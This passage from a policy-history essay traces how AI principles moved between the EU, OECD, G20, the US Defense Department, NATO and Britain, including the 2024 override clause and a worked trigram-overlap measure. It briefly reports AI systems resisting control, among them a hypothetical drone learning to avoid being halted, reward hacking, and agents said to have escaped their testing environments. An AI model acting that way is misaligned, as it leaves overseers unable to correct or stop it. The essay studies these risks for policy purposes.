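| Robustness, security and safety | Technical robustness and safety | robustness, safety |
| Accountability | Accountability | accountability |

All five OECD headings share at least one word with an EU heading, though most of these words were common in technology policy well before 2018. The pairing of robustness with safety is more interesting. The EU draft of December 2018 treated them as separate requirements, but the final version combined them, as the OECD committee had done by March 2019. The groups shared members and made the same choice within a few months of each other, which suggests contact, although the ideas are close enough that drafters could easily have combined them independently.

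Another difference in wording suggests that the OECD did not copy the EU group's list directly. The EU group took "explicability", which included accountability, from the AI4People project, and few people outside that circle used the term. The OECD used "explainability", the usual word among computer scientists, and listed accountability as a separate principle. A committee working from the EU's list would probably have kept the unusual word, as Venezuela's tax officials kept the Mexican references.

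Both texts use "trustworthy AI" as their umbrella term. The OECD may have borrowed it from the title of the EU draft, but the OECD committee had already made trust the purpose of its expert group in May 2018, a month before the EU group first met. Both texts also make the same commercial argument. The EU group hoped for a distinctive European brand of AI, and the OECD's preamble refers to "turning AI trustworthiness into a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". Shared drafters and common ideas explain these similarities better than one committee copying the other's text.

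A clearer case of borrowing came in 2024, when the OECD replaced "capacity for human determination" with "capacity for human agency and oversight". "Human agency and oversight" is the title of the EU's first requirement, which had been public for five years.

### The G20 copy

The G20 copied the OECD principles within weeks. Japan, which held the G20 presidency in 2019, had proposed international AI principles to the G7 in 2016, and two Japanese professors had sat on the OECD expert group. Ministers responsible for trade and the digital economy met in Tsukuba on 8 and 9 June and attached "G20 AI Principles" to their statement. They supported the five OECD principles but only took note of the five recommendations to governments. At the Osaka summit in late June, the leaders welcomed the G20 principles, which the OECD describes as "drawn from the Recommendation".

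The G20 principles are the clearest case of text reuse among the main principle documents, because the G20 openly stated its source and drafted almost nothing itself. Of the 19 countries then in the G20, 11 were OECD members, and Argentina and Brazil had signed the Recommendation in May, so only six were new: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Treating the OECD and G20 principles as two separate signs of international agreement therefore counts the other 13 governments twice.

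China had no part in writing the text. Nobody on the OECD's list of experts represented China, whereas Russia had two members and Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had one each. China has also not adhered to the Recommendation. The non-members of the OECD that had adhered by December 2023 were Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine.

China's endorsement still had some political value. The G20 works by consensus, so the Chinese government could have blocked the principles or insisted on changes. Instead, it accepted the principle that those who develop and operate AI should respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". Other governments could later quote those words to China as ones it had approved.

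The G20 principles committed governments to little, because they are non-binding and lack the OECD's arrangements for reviewing what adherents do. Governments that disagree about what democracy requires can all endorse the phrase "democratic values" and apply their own meaning. In terms of Weyland's distinction, the G20 adopted a general direction, which leaves governments free to go different ways. Emulation best explains why the six newcomers endorsed the principles, since they had no results to learn from and no loan or membership depended on their agreement.

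The endorsement also covered only the 2019 wording, under which AI systems should be safe "in conditions of normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions". That wording had no clause about overriding a system or shutting it down. China's acceptance of the G20 principles in 2019 is therefore not evidence that it agreed to anything about loss of control.

### The 2023 definition and who sets the goals

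The 2019 Recommendation defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". In November 2023 the OECD Council deleted "human-defined" and wrote that a system works "for explicit or implicit objectives". It also added that systems vary in their "adaptiveness after deployment", meaning that some keep changing once in use. The OECD's *What is AI?*, an article on its policy website, includes both the old and new wordings.

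The OECD gave its reasons in an explanatory memorandum, which its digital policy committee approved in December 2023. The memorandum distinguishes four kinds of objective, some of which can overlap:

- Explicit and human-defined. A developer writes the objective into the system, as in a program built to win a game.
- Implicit in rules. A driving system might have a rule to stop at red lights. Its designers want it to avoid accidents and obey the law, but those aims appear nowhere in the system.
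- Implicit in training data. A language model learns to imitate human writing, and absorbs objectives that nobody wrote down. According to the memorandum, even its engineers may be unaware of them.
- Not fully known in advance. A recommendation system might gradually work out what each user likes.

The 2019 definition covered the city office's complaints program because the program had an explicit, human-defined objective, even though that objective was the wrong one. "Human-defined" meant only that people set the goals, whether or not those goals were good, so removing the phrase did not specifically address goal misspecification.

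The change matters more for goals that a system picks up in training. Suppose the office trains the program on ten years of decisions by its clerks, who tended to close complaints quickly on Friday afternoons. The program may learn to do the same, although no manager set that goal and its engineers don't know it is there. The new wording fits such a system well, unlike the 2019 wording, and the memorandum explains how the problem arises. Bengio and colleagues describe a laboratory example of this failure, the agent that learned to go to the coin's usual location.

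In the same memorandum, the OECD says that an AI system's objectives "can always be traced back to a human" who began its development, but also that some systems can develop their own sub-objectives and sometimes set objectives for other systems. Both statements can be true. Knowing who began a system's development matters for deciding who is responsible, but it doesn't show what its objectives are now. Digital Watch's *OECD’s updated AI definition paves the way for EU’s comprehensive AI regulation* attributes the deletion to the ability of AI systems to learn new objectives.

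Another passage in the memorandum resembles the footnote that the EU group deleted in 2019. The OECD explains that if a system keeps adapting after deployment, earlier assurances about its safety may no longer hold. Developers would need assurances for every future version of the system, however its data might change. The EU draft had described much the same problem, which it called "goal-permanence", but only for a future AGI that improved itself. The OECD applied it to ordinary products, though its example is mild. Automated tests could check that a system that was fair when it was certified has not become biased.

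On its own, the definition does not pass the first section's test for wrong goals. It describes what counts as an AI system but recommends no action, and "implicit objectives" may be harmless. The memorandum comes closer to passing because its drafters clearly considered systems whose goals their makers don't know, but they did not say that such a goal could be dangerous.

The new definition has nevertheless had more legal effect than the principles around it. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both adopted it. Whatever their other provisions require, both therefore use a definition that no longer assumes people set an AI system's goals.

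### The override clause of 2024

The OECD Council revised the principles themselves on 3 May 2024. The table compares the old and new wording and shows how each change relates to control.

| Principle | 2019 | Change in 2024 | Bearing on control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 Growth and well-being | Sustainable development, protection of nature | Adds "environmental sustainability" | None |
| 1.2 Values and fairness | "Capacity for human determination" | "Capacity for human agency and oversight"; adds misinformation and misuse | Oversight, mainly against misuse |
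| 1.3 Transparency | General understanding of AI systems | Adds their capabilities and limitations and, where feasible, data sources | Indirect |
| 1.4 Robustness and safety | Safe in normal use and foreseeable misuse; traceability; risk management | Adds override, repair and shutdown; adds information integrity | Direct |
| 1.5 Accountability | Responsibility for proper functioning | Takes over traceability and risk management; lists risks | Loss of control not among the listed risks |

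The most important clause here is 1.4(b), which says mechanisms should be in place to ensure that people can override, repair or decommission AI systems safely if they "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". Digital Policy Alert, which compared the two versions, counts it as one of three new provisions. The other two concern misinformation and the integrity of information.

On its wording alone, the clause only partly passes the test. "Undesired behaviour" would cover the complaints program closing cases unanswered, but it would equally cover a lift that stops between floors. The clause also assumes that the mechanisms would work. The situation it describes does not include a system that hides its behaviour or copies itself before anyone reaches the switch. The wording is weaker than in the surrounding clauses because it is unclear who should act. Elsewhere the principles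 set out what "AI actors", meaning the organisations and people that build or run AI, should do, but this clause says only that "mechanisms should be in place, as appropriate".

The *Report on the Implementation of the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (OECD, 2024), which explained the proposed changes to ministers before they adopted the revision, is more explicit. Paragraph 51 connects the override clause to discussions about the "risk of humans losing control over AI systems", a main topic at the British AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The drafters therefore had loss of control in mind, and they took the subject from that intergovernmental meeting, held six months before the revision.

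Hardly any of this reasoning reached the people who use the principles. The executive summary of the OECD's report mentions only mechanisms to deal with potential harm or undesired behaviour. The official background note printed with the OECD's Recommendation says that the change addresses "safety concerns". An official who read only these summaries would not learn why the clause was there. The EU group also cut the explanation from its final guidelines, along with its proposal for research. The OECD, by contrast, added a practical safeguard and left the explanation in a separate document.

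The revised clause on human oversight shows how narrow the change was. The OECD now specifies that oversight should also address deliberate or accidental misuse, and uses the system wasn't designed for. These are all problems with how people use a system. The OECD's report mentions technical failures and unforeseen circumstances, but treats them as causes of unintentional misuse. The list doesn't include a system that pursues the wrong objective while the right people are using it for the right purpose.

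The OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, an article published after the revision, says the principles deal with "tangible AI risks" in areas such as cybersecurity, misuse and privacy "rather than hypothetical scenarios", which the organisation handles in other ways. The article is opinion and not official policy, but this claim is hard to reconcile with paragraph 51. Many people in 2024 would have considered loss of control hypothetical, yet it was the stated reason for the override clause, one of the three new provisions.

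The OECD also formed an expert group on AI futures in April 2023. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (2023), which sets out the group's purpose, says experts broadly agree that governments should plan for the possibility of AGI and reduce its risks well before anyone builds it, even though they disagree on how likely it is and when it might come. The EU group had failed to agree on a similar statement in 2019.

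One person was involved in both discussions. The OECD (2024) summary of the futures group's fifth meeting lists Francesca Rossi as a co-chair, together with Michael Schönstein, a German official who had been on the OECD expert group of 2018 and 2019. The third co-chair was Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist known for arguing that machines become dangerous when people give them fixed objectives that turn out to be wrong. So by 2023 the OECD was taking advice from one of the best-known writers on goal misspecification. It kept most of that advice in a separate programme of work, where governments could study the subject without having to agree on a principle about it.

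### What governments told the OECD

The 2024 report also contains the results of a questionnaire that the OECD sent in December 2023 to delegates of its Working Party on AI Governance. This is the permanent body of government representatives that now uses the expert group's old abbreviation, AIGO. Some questions were about the principles, and others, taken from an earlier survey of G7 governments, were about the opportunities and risks of advanced AI.

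Most respondents considered disinformation and threats to cybersecurity to be the main risks. Most also named bias and discrimination, and risks to safety. Three added their own concerns: threats to security, damage to social cohesion, and threats to human rights and democratic processes. The report's discussion of these answers does not mention loss of control or give the number of governments that chose it.

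The survey had too few respondents to show what governments in general believed. Figure 4.2, the chart of risks, draws on seven respondents, although 46 countries had adhered to the Recommendation. Seventeen answered the parallel question on opportunities, so "seven" could be a misprint, but even 17 would be well under half. The questions also limited the answers, because respondents picked five items from a prepared list and the OECD asked which risks generative AI posed "to achieving national and regional goals". A delegate thinking about a national digital strategy would naturally choose disinformation over an AI that evades its operators.

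When the OECD asked governments about their policy priorities for advanced AI, they ranked "governance" first for both importance and urgency. Their other important priorities included the "alignment of AI systems objectives and human values". Some delegates may have meant preventing AI systems from pursuing the wrong goals, which is what the phrase sounds like, but others could have had fairness in mind. Elsewhere, the same report uses "values-alignment" for policies that promote human rights, such as impact assessments for algorithms in Dutch public offices.

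The main complaint, made by several governments, was that the principles were so general that they were hard to turn into practical measures. Some asked for technical standards or certification. One government, which the report does not name, questioned how well the principles would work against the risks of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, and wanted additional methods for checking such systems.

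These answers don't explain the override clause. Respondents ranked safety among the major risks, but the OECD said it added the clause because of the Bletchley summit. Without the summit, the 2024 revision would probably have been about disinformation, privacy and intellectual property, which the OECD also stressed. Its announcement of the new text mentioned privacy, intellectual property rights, safety and information integrity, and reported 47 adherents, now including the EU (OECD, 2024).

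### AI agents and an unchanged text

The OECD has not revised the principles since May 2024. Separate OECD papers cover AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction. *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (February 2026) collects the features that existing definitions of agents share and matches them to the parts of the OECD's definition of an AI system. *Agentic AI in organisations* (September 2026) reports on interviews about how organisations deploy and govern agents.

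Fitting agents into the existing definition is convenient for governments that have already written it into law, but it is less clear that the definition captures what is new about agents. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examined eleven regulatory and industry frameworks, including the OECD's, and found that legal definitions confuse what a model can do with how developers build an agent around it. The distinction matters for control. The model inside the complaints program may be the same one that another office uses to draft letters, but it becomes much harder to stop when someone gives it passwords, a budget and the ability to rent computers.

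Some companies already assess risk on that basis. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 1 December 2026) analysed reports that 31 organisations had submitted under a voluntary scheme linked to the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Twenty-six of the organisations build or deploy agents, and 20 of those described specific ways of identifying the risks. Only eight described looking beyond the model to the tools, data and other systems that an agent can reach. One very small firm checks each tool for "what it could do without human action", a more searching question than anything in the OECD principles.

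These figures probably make the industry look better than it is, because organisations that volunteer to report on their safeguards are likely to have better ones than those that don't. Eighteen of the 26 did not describe the wider kind of assessment. An organisation that has never listed what its agent can reach will have trouble showing that it can override or decommission the agent safely, as clause 1.4(b) recommends.

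The OECD has also published guidance to help companies apply the principles when they check for harm in their operations and supply chains. OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups, had lobbied for strong wording for two years. In its paper *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, it welcomed the approach but complained that the final text fails to identify the many risks AI poses to people and the environment.

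By December 2026, the OECD had published on its website *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, in which Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé refer to agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google that had got out of their testing environments. They argue that governments can't reliably estimate the probability of such events, so they should make society more resilient by reducing vulnerabilities, stopping harm from spreading and keeping the ability to change course. Like the 2024 article on tangible risks, this one gives its authors' opinion, not the OECD's. But it undermines the earlier article's distinction between tangible risks that belonged in the principles and hypothetical ones that didn't.

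Under the Recommendation, the committee has until May 2029, five years after the latest revision, to deliver its next report on whether the principles are still relevant. It can wait until then to reconsider that division.

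## Defence principles from the Pentagon to NATO

In February 2020, four years before the OECD added its override clause, the US Department of Defense adopted one, promising to build AI systems so that people could "disengage or deactivate" them if they behaved in unintended ways. NATO adopted very similar words in October 2021, and the United States put them into a declaration on military AI that it offered to other governments in 2023. Britain approved NATO's principles but wrote its own set in different language in June 2022.

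### Who wrote the American principles

In July 2018 the US Department of Defense asked the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers, to propose principles for AI. Eric Schmidt, formerly executive chairman of Google's parent company, led the Board. It issued its proposal on 31 October 2019, after 15 months of private deliberation and public meetings (Klare 2019, *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*). Heather Roff, a military ethics researcher whom the Board engaged for the project, wrote the proposal with members of the Board's science and technology subcommittee.

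The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* has five headings: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Responsible" means that people exercise judgement and answer for the results. Roff later explained it by saying that nobody blames a rock for falling off a mountain. "Equitable" covers unintended bias, "traceable" covers documentation and auditing, "reliable" means testing a system for a defined use throughout its life, and "governable" covers stopping a system.

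More than 100 experts contributed, and the public sent in almost 200 pages of comments. Over 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians scrutinised a draft. Jack Clark of OpenAI, who also sat on the OECD expert group, attended the Board's consultations. So did Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, and a representative of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. A working group inside the department, which met monthly from August 2018, included officials from "close partner nations" that the Board doesn't name. Some allied governments could therefore follow the drafting long before NATO began drafting its own principles.

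The Defense Innovation Board said it derived its *AI Principles* mainly from commitments the department already had, such as the Constitution and the law of war, and that it also reviewed civilian lists, including the Asilomar principles. According to a footnote in the longer supporting document, the Board chose the word "traceable" to align with the OECD principles, which the United States had approved that May. The Board found no other armed force with a comparable set of principles.

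The department adopted the five principles in February 2020 with some changes. Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* reported that Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the head of the department's AI centre, attributed most of the changes to lawyers. Under "responsible", people must exercise "judgment and care", where the Board had only "judgment". Under "reliable", "robustness" became "effectiveness". These small edits make it possible to tell which American version a later drafter used.

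### NATO, Britain and the 2023 declaration

| Text | Drafters | Stated basis | Provision for stopping a system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Board's proposal, October 2019 | Roff and a subcommittee | Existing defence ethics, law of war, OECD for one heading | Human or automated shutdown |
| Defense Department, February 2020 | Department officials and lawyers | The Board's proposal | Ability to disengage or deactivate |
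| NATO, October 2021 | NATO staff and member governments | Existing ethical, legal and policy commitments | Ability to take steps such as deactivation |
| Britain, June 2022 | Ministry of Defence, with a government advisory centre on data ethics | Consultation with specialists | None among the principles |
| Political declaration, February and November 2023 | US officials, then revised after talks with other governments | International law | Ability to disengage or deactivate |

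NATO's six principles are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The last five correspond to the five American headings, and lawfulness is new. NATO has published a summary of the strategy that sets out the principles, but no drafts or minutes, so the wording is the best evidence of their origin.

That wording points to both American versions. NATO asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and "care" is the word the department added. But its reliability principle covers "safety, security, and robustness", which is the Board's phrase and not the department's. "Robustness" alone would prove little, because the OECD and the EU expert group used it too. The stronger evidence is that NATO bases its principles on "existing and widely accepted ethical, legal, and policy commitments", and the Board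 had traced its own to "existing and widely accepted ethical and legal commitments". NATO's drafters either had the Board's report or worked with someone who knew it well.

American allies did not have to copy the American principles, and Britain wrote its own. Its five headings are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Under responsibility, the Ministry of Defence calls for "clearly defined means by which human control is exercised" throughout a system's life. This refers to control more directly than anything in the American principles, but the British list doesn't mention switching a system off. The ministry had, or could easily have had, contact with the American drafters' circle. In January 2022 Brookings (2022), a Washington research institute, brought Roff together with specialists from other countries and organisations to compare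 how they were applying their defence principles. Such contact evidently led to principles that covered similar topics in different words.

The US government launched its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in The Hague in February 2023. The first version repeated the second half of the "governable" clause almost word for word. The version that other states endorsed that November instead refers to responding "when such systems demonstrate unintended behavior", which matches NATO's phrasing. The US had apparently adopted NATO's slightly altered version of its own wording. The February version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November version left that out.

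### A worked measure of text reuse

The table sets out the "governable" clause, as the Department of Defense published it, beside NATO's "governability" clause.

| Part of the clause | United States, 2020 | NATO, 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | The Department will design and engineer AI capabilities to fulfill their intended functions | AI applications will be developed and used according to their intended functions |
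| Interaction | (nothing) | and will allow for: appropriate human-machine interaction; |
| Detection | while possessing the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, | the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences; |
| Stopping | and the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems | and the ability to take steps, such as disengagement or deactivation of systems, |
| Trigger | that demonstrate unintended behavior | when such systems demonstrate unintended behaviour |

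A common way to measure the overlap is to break each clause into every run of three consecutive words. The first three runs in the American clause are "the department will", "department will design" and "will design and". The count here ignores punctuation and capitals, treats "human-machine" as one word, and treats "behavior" and "behaviour" as the same.

The American clause has 36 words and so 34 three-word sequences, but "the ability to" occurs twice, which leaves 33 distinct ones. NATO's has 46 words and 44 sequences, with the same repetition, so 43 are distinct. Eleven sequences occur in both:

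- their intended functions
- the ability to
- ability to detect
- to detect and
- detect and avoid
- and avoid unintended
- avoid unintended consequences
- unintended consequences and
- consequences and the
- and the ability
- demonstrate unintended behaviour

The two clauses together contain 33 + 43 − 11 = 65 distinct sequences. The overlap is 11 ÷ 65, or about 17%.

That sounds low for two texts that look so alike, but changing one word in the middle of a sentence changes three sequences, so light editing reduces the score quickly. For comparison, the department openly based its clause on the Board's, and those two have 12 shared sequences out of 62, or 19%. NATO's clause is therefore nearly as close to the department's as the department's is to its acknowledged source. The OECD's 2019 clause on robustness and safety shares no three-word sequence with the American clause.

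The position of the matches is stronger evidence of borrowing than the percentage. Nine of the eleven sequences, all but the first and last in the list, come from a single twelve-word run that starts with "the ability to detect" and ends with "and the ability to". Two committees would be very unlikely to write that run independently. The borrowing almost certainly went from Washington to NATO, since the American text came out 20 months earlier and the Board's version earlier still.

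The figure alone could not have established that direction, because it is the same whichever clause comes first. It also can't show why NATO's members accepted the wording. They might have admired the American principles, found it convenient to use a text that their most powerful member had already approved, or accepted a proposal from American officials. The United States was one of the governments adopting the strategy, so it was partly copying its own principles.

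Overlap also does not measure agreement in meaning. Adding "not" before "possessing" would reverse the American clause but break only two of its sequences. The table shows a real difference in meaning. The department promises a capability to deactivate its systems, whereas NATO asks for the ability to take steps, with deactivation as just one example.

### Weapons safety or fear of disobedient machines

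The OECD's 2019 principles had no clause about stopping an AI system. The EU expert group asked about a stop button, but only in its trial checklist. The American military made the ability to stop a system a principle, perhaps because armed forces have long needed ways to halt dangerous equipment. The drafters may also have worried about AI that resists control.

Directive 3000.09, the department's 2012 rules on autonomy in weapons, strongly supports the first explanation. It required "traceable feedback" on a system's status and clear procedures for operators to "activate and deactivate system functions". Its purpose was to prevent unintended engagements, meaning attacks on people or things that nobody meant to attack. The directive also used the phrase "loss of control", but the phrase referred to control passing to "unauthorized parties", such as hackers. The Board quoted the directive's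 standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and recommended that the department keep using it.

The Defense Innovation Board's other military concern was escalation, and its proposed clause referred to "unintended escalatory or other behavior". Suppose one navy's patrol system treats a fast approach as a threat and speeds up to block it, while the other navy's system treats the blocking move as an attack. Both systems work as designed, but together they could start a battle before an officer has read the first alert. The Board compared this to a stock-market crash caused by automated trading. It suggested equivalents of the circuit breakers that halt trading, such as limiting the force a system may use or separating AI systems for cyber operations from one another. Its proposal therefore allowed for "human or automated" shutdown. The department's lawyers removed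 "human or automated" and "escalatory", so the final clause shows less clearly what the Board feared.

But the supporting document also shows concern about control. In a footnote to the "governable" principle, the Board wrote that "concerns over AI systems learning and evolving to disobey commands are not unreasonable", and gave this as a reason for the principle's wording. The same footnote explains why the wording isn't stronger. The Board had considered whether the department should design AI systems that people can disable completely, but noted that some existing weapons can't be turned off or called back after a certain point, and that a higher standard for AI could constrain the department.

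The Board also cited research on safe interruptibility, which deals with how to stop a learning system without teaching it to avoid being stopped. For example, a supply drone might earn points for each delivery while its operators keep halting it near a busy road. Because the halts lower its score, it could learn to choose routes where the operators can't reach it. The Board reported recent results suggesting that such systems can learn to perform well despite interruptions, but it called the problem "no easy task". In its discussion of reliability, it listed "mis-specifying a goal or value-function" among the faults that testers should look for.

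So the supporting document fully passes the first section's test for wrong goals and resistance to correction. The adopted clause passes only in part because, like the OECD's override clause, it covers ordinary faults equally well and assumes that the shutdown will work. The Board devotes far more of its explanation to weapons safety and escalation than to disobedience, and some such clause would probably have appeared without the newer worry about disobedience. Still, the Board recorded in a footnote that it had AI resisting control in mind, which is rare for a 2019 principle.

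The Board is more likely to have got that worry from its reading than from lobbying. The Future of Life Institute's *Comments for DIB meeting* (2019) urged the Board to adopt the Asilomar principles, but the two principles it quoted concerned safety and finding the causes of harm, not superintelligence. The institute did ask for tests of "alignment with human preferences", and it listed reward hacking, where a system gets a high score without doing the intended task, among the weaknesses of existing AI. The Board interviewed one of the institute's advisers but used neither phrase in its principles. It took its material on interruption and failure from papers by researchers at DeepMind, Microsoft, Oxford and Cambridge.

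### Ochigame's charge of corporate influence

Rodrigo Ochigame had spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in the AI ethics group of Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab. Two months after the Board's proposal, Ochigame argued in *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019) that technology companies had funded academic work on "ethical AI" as part of a strategy to avoid legal restrictions. The Board's work was one example. MIT had provided input, Ito had served as an expert consultant, and the Board cited ethics researchers at Google, Microsoft and IBM as well as academics sponsored by a $27 million fund linked to Ito. Executives from Google, Microsoft and Facebook sat on the Board, and its recommendations appeared within a week of Microsoft winning a $10 billion Pentagon cloud computing contract.

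Ito did not respond to the outlet's requests for comment, and neither he nor the Board appears to have answered the article publicly since.

Ochigame's factual claims are sound where they can be compared with the Board's own documents, which list Ito among the participants and cite the companies' research. The conclusion about influence is weaker, at least as an account of the wording. Ochigame shows that companies had made "fairness" the centre of their ethics programmes, but the Board deliberately avoided the word, explaining that the department wants an unfair advantage over its enemies and that some systems should be biased towards hitting combatants and sparing civilians. Here the Board followed military doctrine over the companies' preferred vocabulary. On "governable", however, research from company laboratories helped bring the problem of control into the Board's report.

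Ochigame's larger complaint was that voluntary ethics crowds out prohibition, and the Board's report is harder to defend on that point. Some people told the Board that governments should ban autonomous weapons in advance. The Board acknowledged them in a footnote, referred readers to an appendix on the law of war, and proposed no ban.

### The American principles since January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads what the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, issued a new AI strategy. He neither mentioned nor withdrew the five principles, but he ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy (Department of War, 2026).

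Hegseth redefined "responsible AI", the department's usual shorthand for the five principles. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the term now means "objectively truthful" AI, used securely and within the law, and that "equitable AI" was over. Roff replied in WBUR's *Why the Pentagon wants AI without guardrails* (2026) that the "equitable" principle had concerned unintended mathematical bias, including in pay rises. She found the status of the principles hard to describe, but said people in the Pentagon were still discussing responsible AI.

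Defense One (2026) reported that the strategy treats responsible AI and ethics as "blockers" to eliminate. That goes slightly beyond the memorandum, whose section on blockers lists data sharing, security approvals, contracting, hiring, and testing and certification. The inclusion of testing matters because the "reliable" principle depends on it. Hegseth also created a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The five principles are departmental policy, so it appears the board could waive them.

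The published memorandum contains no requirement for human judgement or control. One of its projects is to develop AI agents for military decisions, from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", which means carrying out the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but didn't define alignment. If he meant whether AI systems pursue the goals people intend, he was openly accepting a risk that most principle documents never mention, but he may have meant agreement among the department's own offices.

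The older rules have not disappeared. The department revised Directive 3000.09 in January 2023 and required AI in autonomous weapons to be consistent with the five principles. Roff still described the directive as current policy in March 2026. It requires senior approval and testing, but the department may build, buy and use weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. Roff also corrected the common misunderstanding, which appears in PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*, that the directive requires humans to be in control of automated weapons. The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* cites both Hegseth's strategy and an earlier Defense Department one as its authority, which suggests that officials see the new policy as adding to the old one rather than completely replacing it.

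The dispute over human control has since moved into contracts. Hegseth ordered that contracts for AI services should allow "any lawful use". Anthropic, now led by Amodei, refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that attack without human oversight. In late February 2026 Hegseth had the company designated a risk to the department's supply chain. Amodei said current AI was too unpredictable for fully autonomous weapons. Roff doubted that any military wants a weapon that launches itself, and asked where Anthropic would draw the line between full and partial autonomy. She thought the harder problem was a system, such as an unmanned submarine, that is deployed for weeks and might learn new behaviour in that time.

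NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024 and kept all six principles, including a governability clause based on the American one.

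## National strategies, donors and consultants

Civilian governments drew on a few earlier texts too, and many acknowledge it. By January 2024, 41 of the 46 countries that had adhered to the OECD Recommendation had a national AI strategy. Some openly took their principles from the OECD or the EU. Others had help from consultants, foreign donors or UNESCO, and in those cases it is harder to tell who chose the wording.

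### Governments that name their source

In its 2024 report to ministers, the OECD listed the governments that had used its AI principles. Israel and Britain had written cross-sector principles that reflected the OECD's. Korea had built the OECD principles into its national strategy and ethical standards, Türkiye into its strategy, and Italy into a programme for 2022 to 2024. Lithuania had included some of them. Denmark and Ireland had used them in guidance for public bodies, and Mexico in recommendations on personal data.

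Most of this information came from the governments themselves, in answer to questions from the OECD, whose principles they had signed, so they had little reason to play down its influence. The dates also raise doubts about some of the claims. Lithuania published its strategy in spring 2019, shortly before the OECD adopted the Recommendation, so the strategy could only have drawn on a draft or on what Lithuania's delegates had heard. The OECD also lists Japan's research and development guidelines among those "largely aligned" with its principles, but Japan had published them in draft in 2017, so if either text influenced the other, Japan's influenced the OECD's.

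The OECD's wider evidence is weaker still. Officials in 70 jurisdictions report their AI policies to it twice a year, and by January 2024 its database held 1,020 of them. The OECD matches these policies to its own ten headings and finds "significant commonalities" between national strategies and its principles. But the headings are so broad that almost any AI policy fits one of them. Under "inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being", for example, the OECD counts a French scheme that helps small firms adopt AI and a Portuguese project against illegal fishing, though either government could have acted without reading the OECD principles.

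A government's own document is better evidence, particularly if it names the source and readers can compare the two texts, as they can with Britain's 2023 white paper.

### Britain's five principles

In March 2023 the UK government proposed that existing regulators, such as those for medicines or finance, should apply five principles to AI in their own fields. It wrote that these "build on, and reflect our commitment to" the OECD's principles.

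| OECD principle (2019) | British principle (2023) | Main change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | None | Left out |
| Human-centred values and fairness | Fairness | Tied to existing law, such as the Equality Act |
| Transparency and explainability | Appropriate transparency and explainability | Depends on the level of risk |
| Robustness, security and safety | Safety, security and robustness | The same three nouns in reverse order |
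| Accountability | Accountability and governance | Adds oversight of supply and use |
| Part of transparency and explainability | Contestability and redress | Becomes a principle of its own |

In an earlier policy paper, from 2022, the government had kept safety separate from security and robustness. It merged them for the white paper because the ideas overlapped so much, and the result matched the OECD's combination. Officials who knew the OECD text may have moved towards it, but they could also have noticed the overlap themselves.

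Little of the OECD's wording survives in the principles. The British safety principle begins "AI systems should function in a robust, secure and safe way". Of the 55 distinct three-word sequences in the full sentence and the OECD's 2019 clause on safety, only three, or about 5%, appear in both. The overlap between NATO's clause on governability and the American one was 17%, although NATO didn't name a source. A low overlap therefore doesn't rule out borrowing, because a government can take another body's ideas, credit it, and still write its own sentences.

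The explanation of accountability is much closer. Both the white paper and the OECD's 2024 report define it as "the expectation that organisations or individuals will" ensure the proper functioning of AI systems throughout their life cycle, and the two passages continue in similar words. The British text is a year older than the OECD report, so Britain can't have copied the wording from that report. Both texts probably draw on an explanation of the principle that the OECD had already published on its policy website.

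Britain's omissions bear on human control, because its fairness principle has no equivalent of the OECD's "capacity for human determination". The white paper's section on what makes AI different deals with control better than the principles do. In it, the government singled out two features, adaptivity and autonomy. It warned that AI systems can develop abilities their programmers did not envisage, and that some make decisions "without the express intent or ongoing control of a human". It also explained that a system may pursue its goal in a way nobody foresaw.

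That description fits the city office's complaints program. But the government concluded from it only that regulators would find it hard to explain outcomes and decide who was responsible. The safety principle calls only for systems to work reliably "as intended" and for people to keep managing the risks. It doesn't address whether the intended goal is right, or what to do if a system resists correction. Britain had written about long-term risks from AI in its 2021 strategy, so its officials knew of the subject.

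The principles also had no legal force. The UK government said it expected to require regulators by law to take account of them once Parliament had time, but in February 2024 its *Implementing the UK's AI regulatory principles* still described them as voluntary and left their use to regulators' discretion. By then ministers were describing the risks differently, though the five principles had not changed. The foreword to *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the government's response to the consultation on the white paper, lists "autonomy risks" beside misuse and harm to society.

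### Whether the United States followed the EU

American officials rarely say they borrowed from Europe, but Harrison (2024), in *International Norm Dynamics of AI Ethics*, argues that they moved step by step towards the EU's position between 2018 and 2023. Harrison compared official documents from both sides and attributed the shift to emulation and competition.

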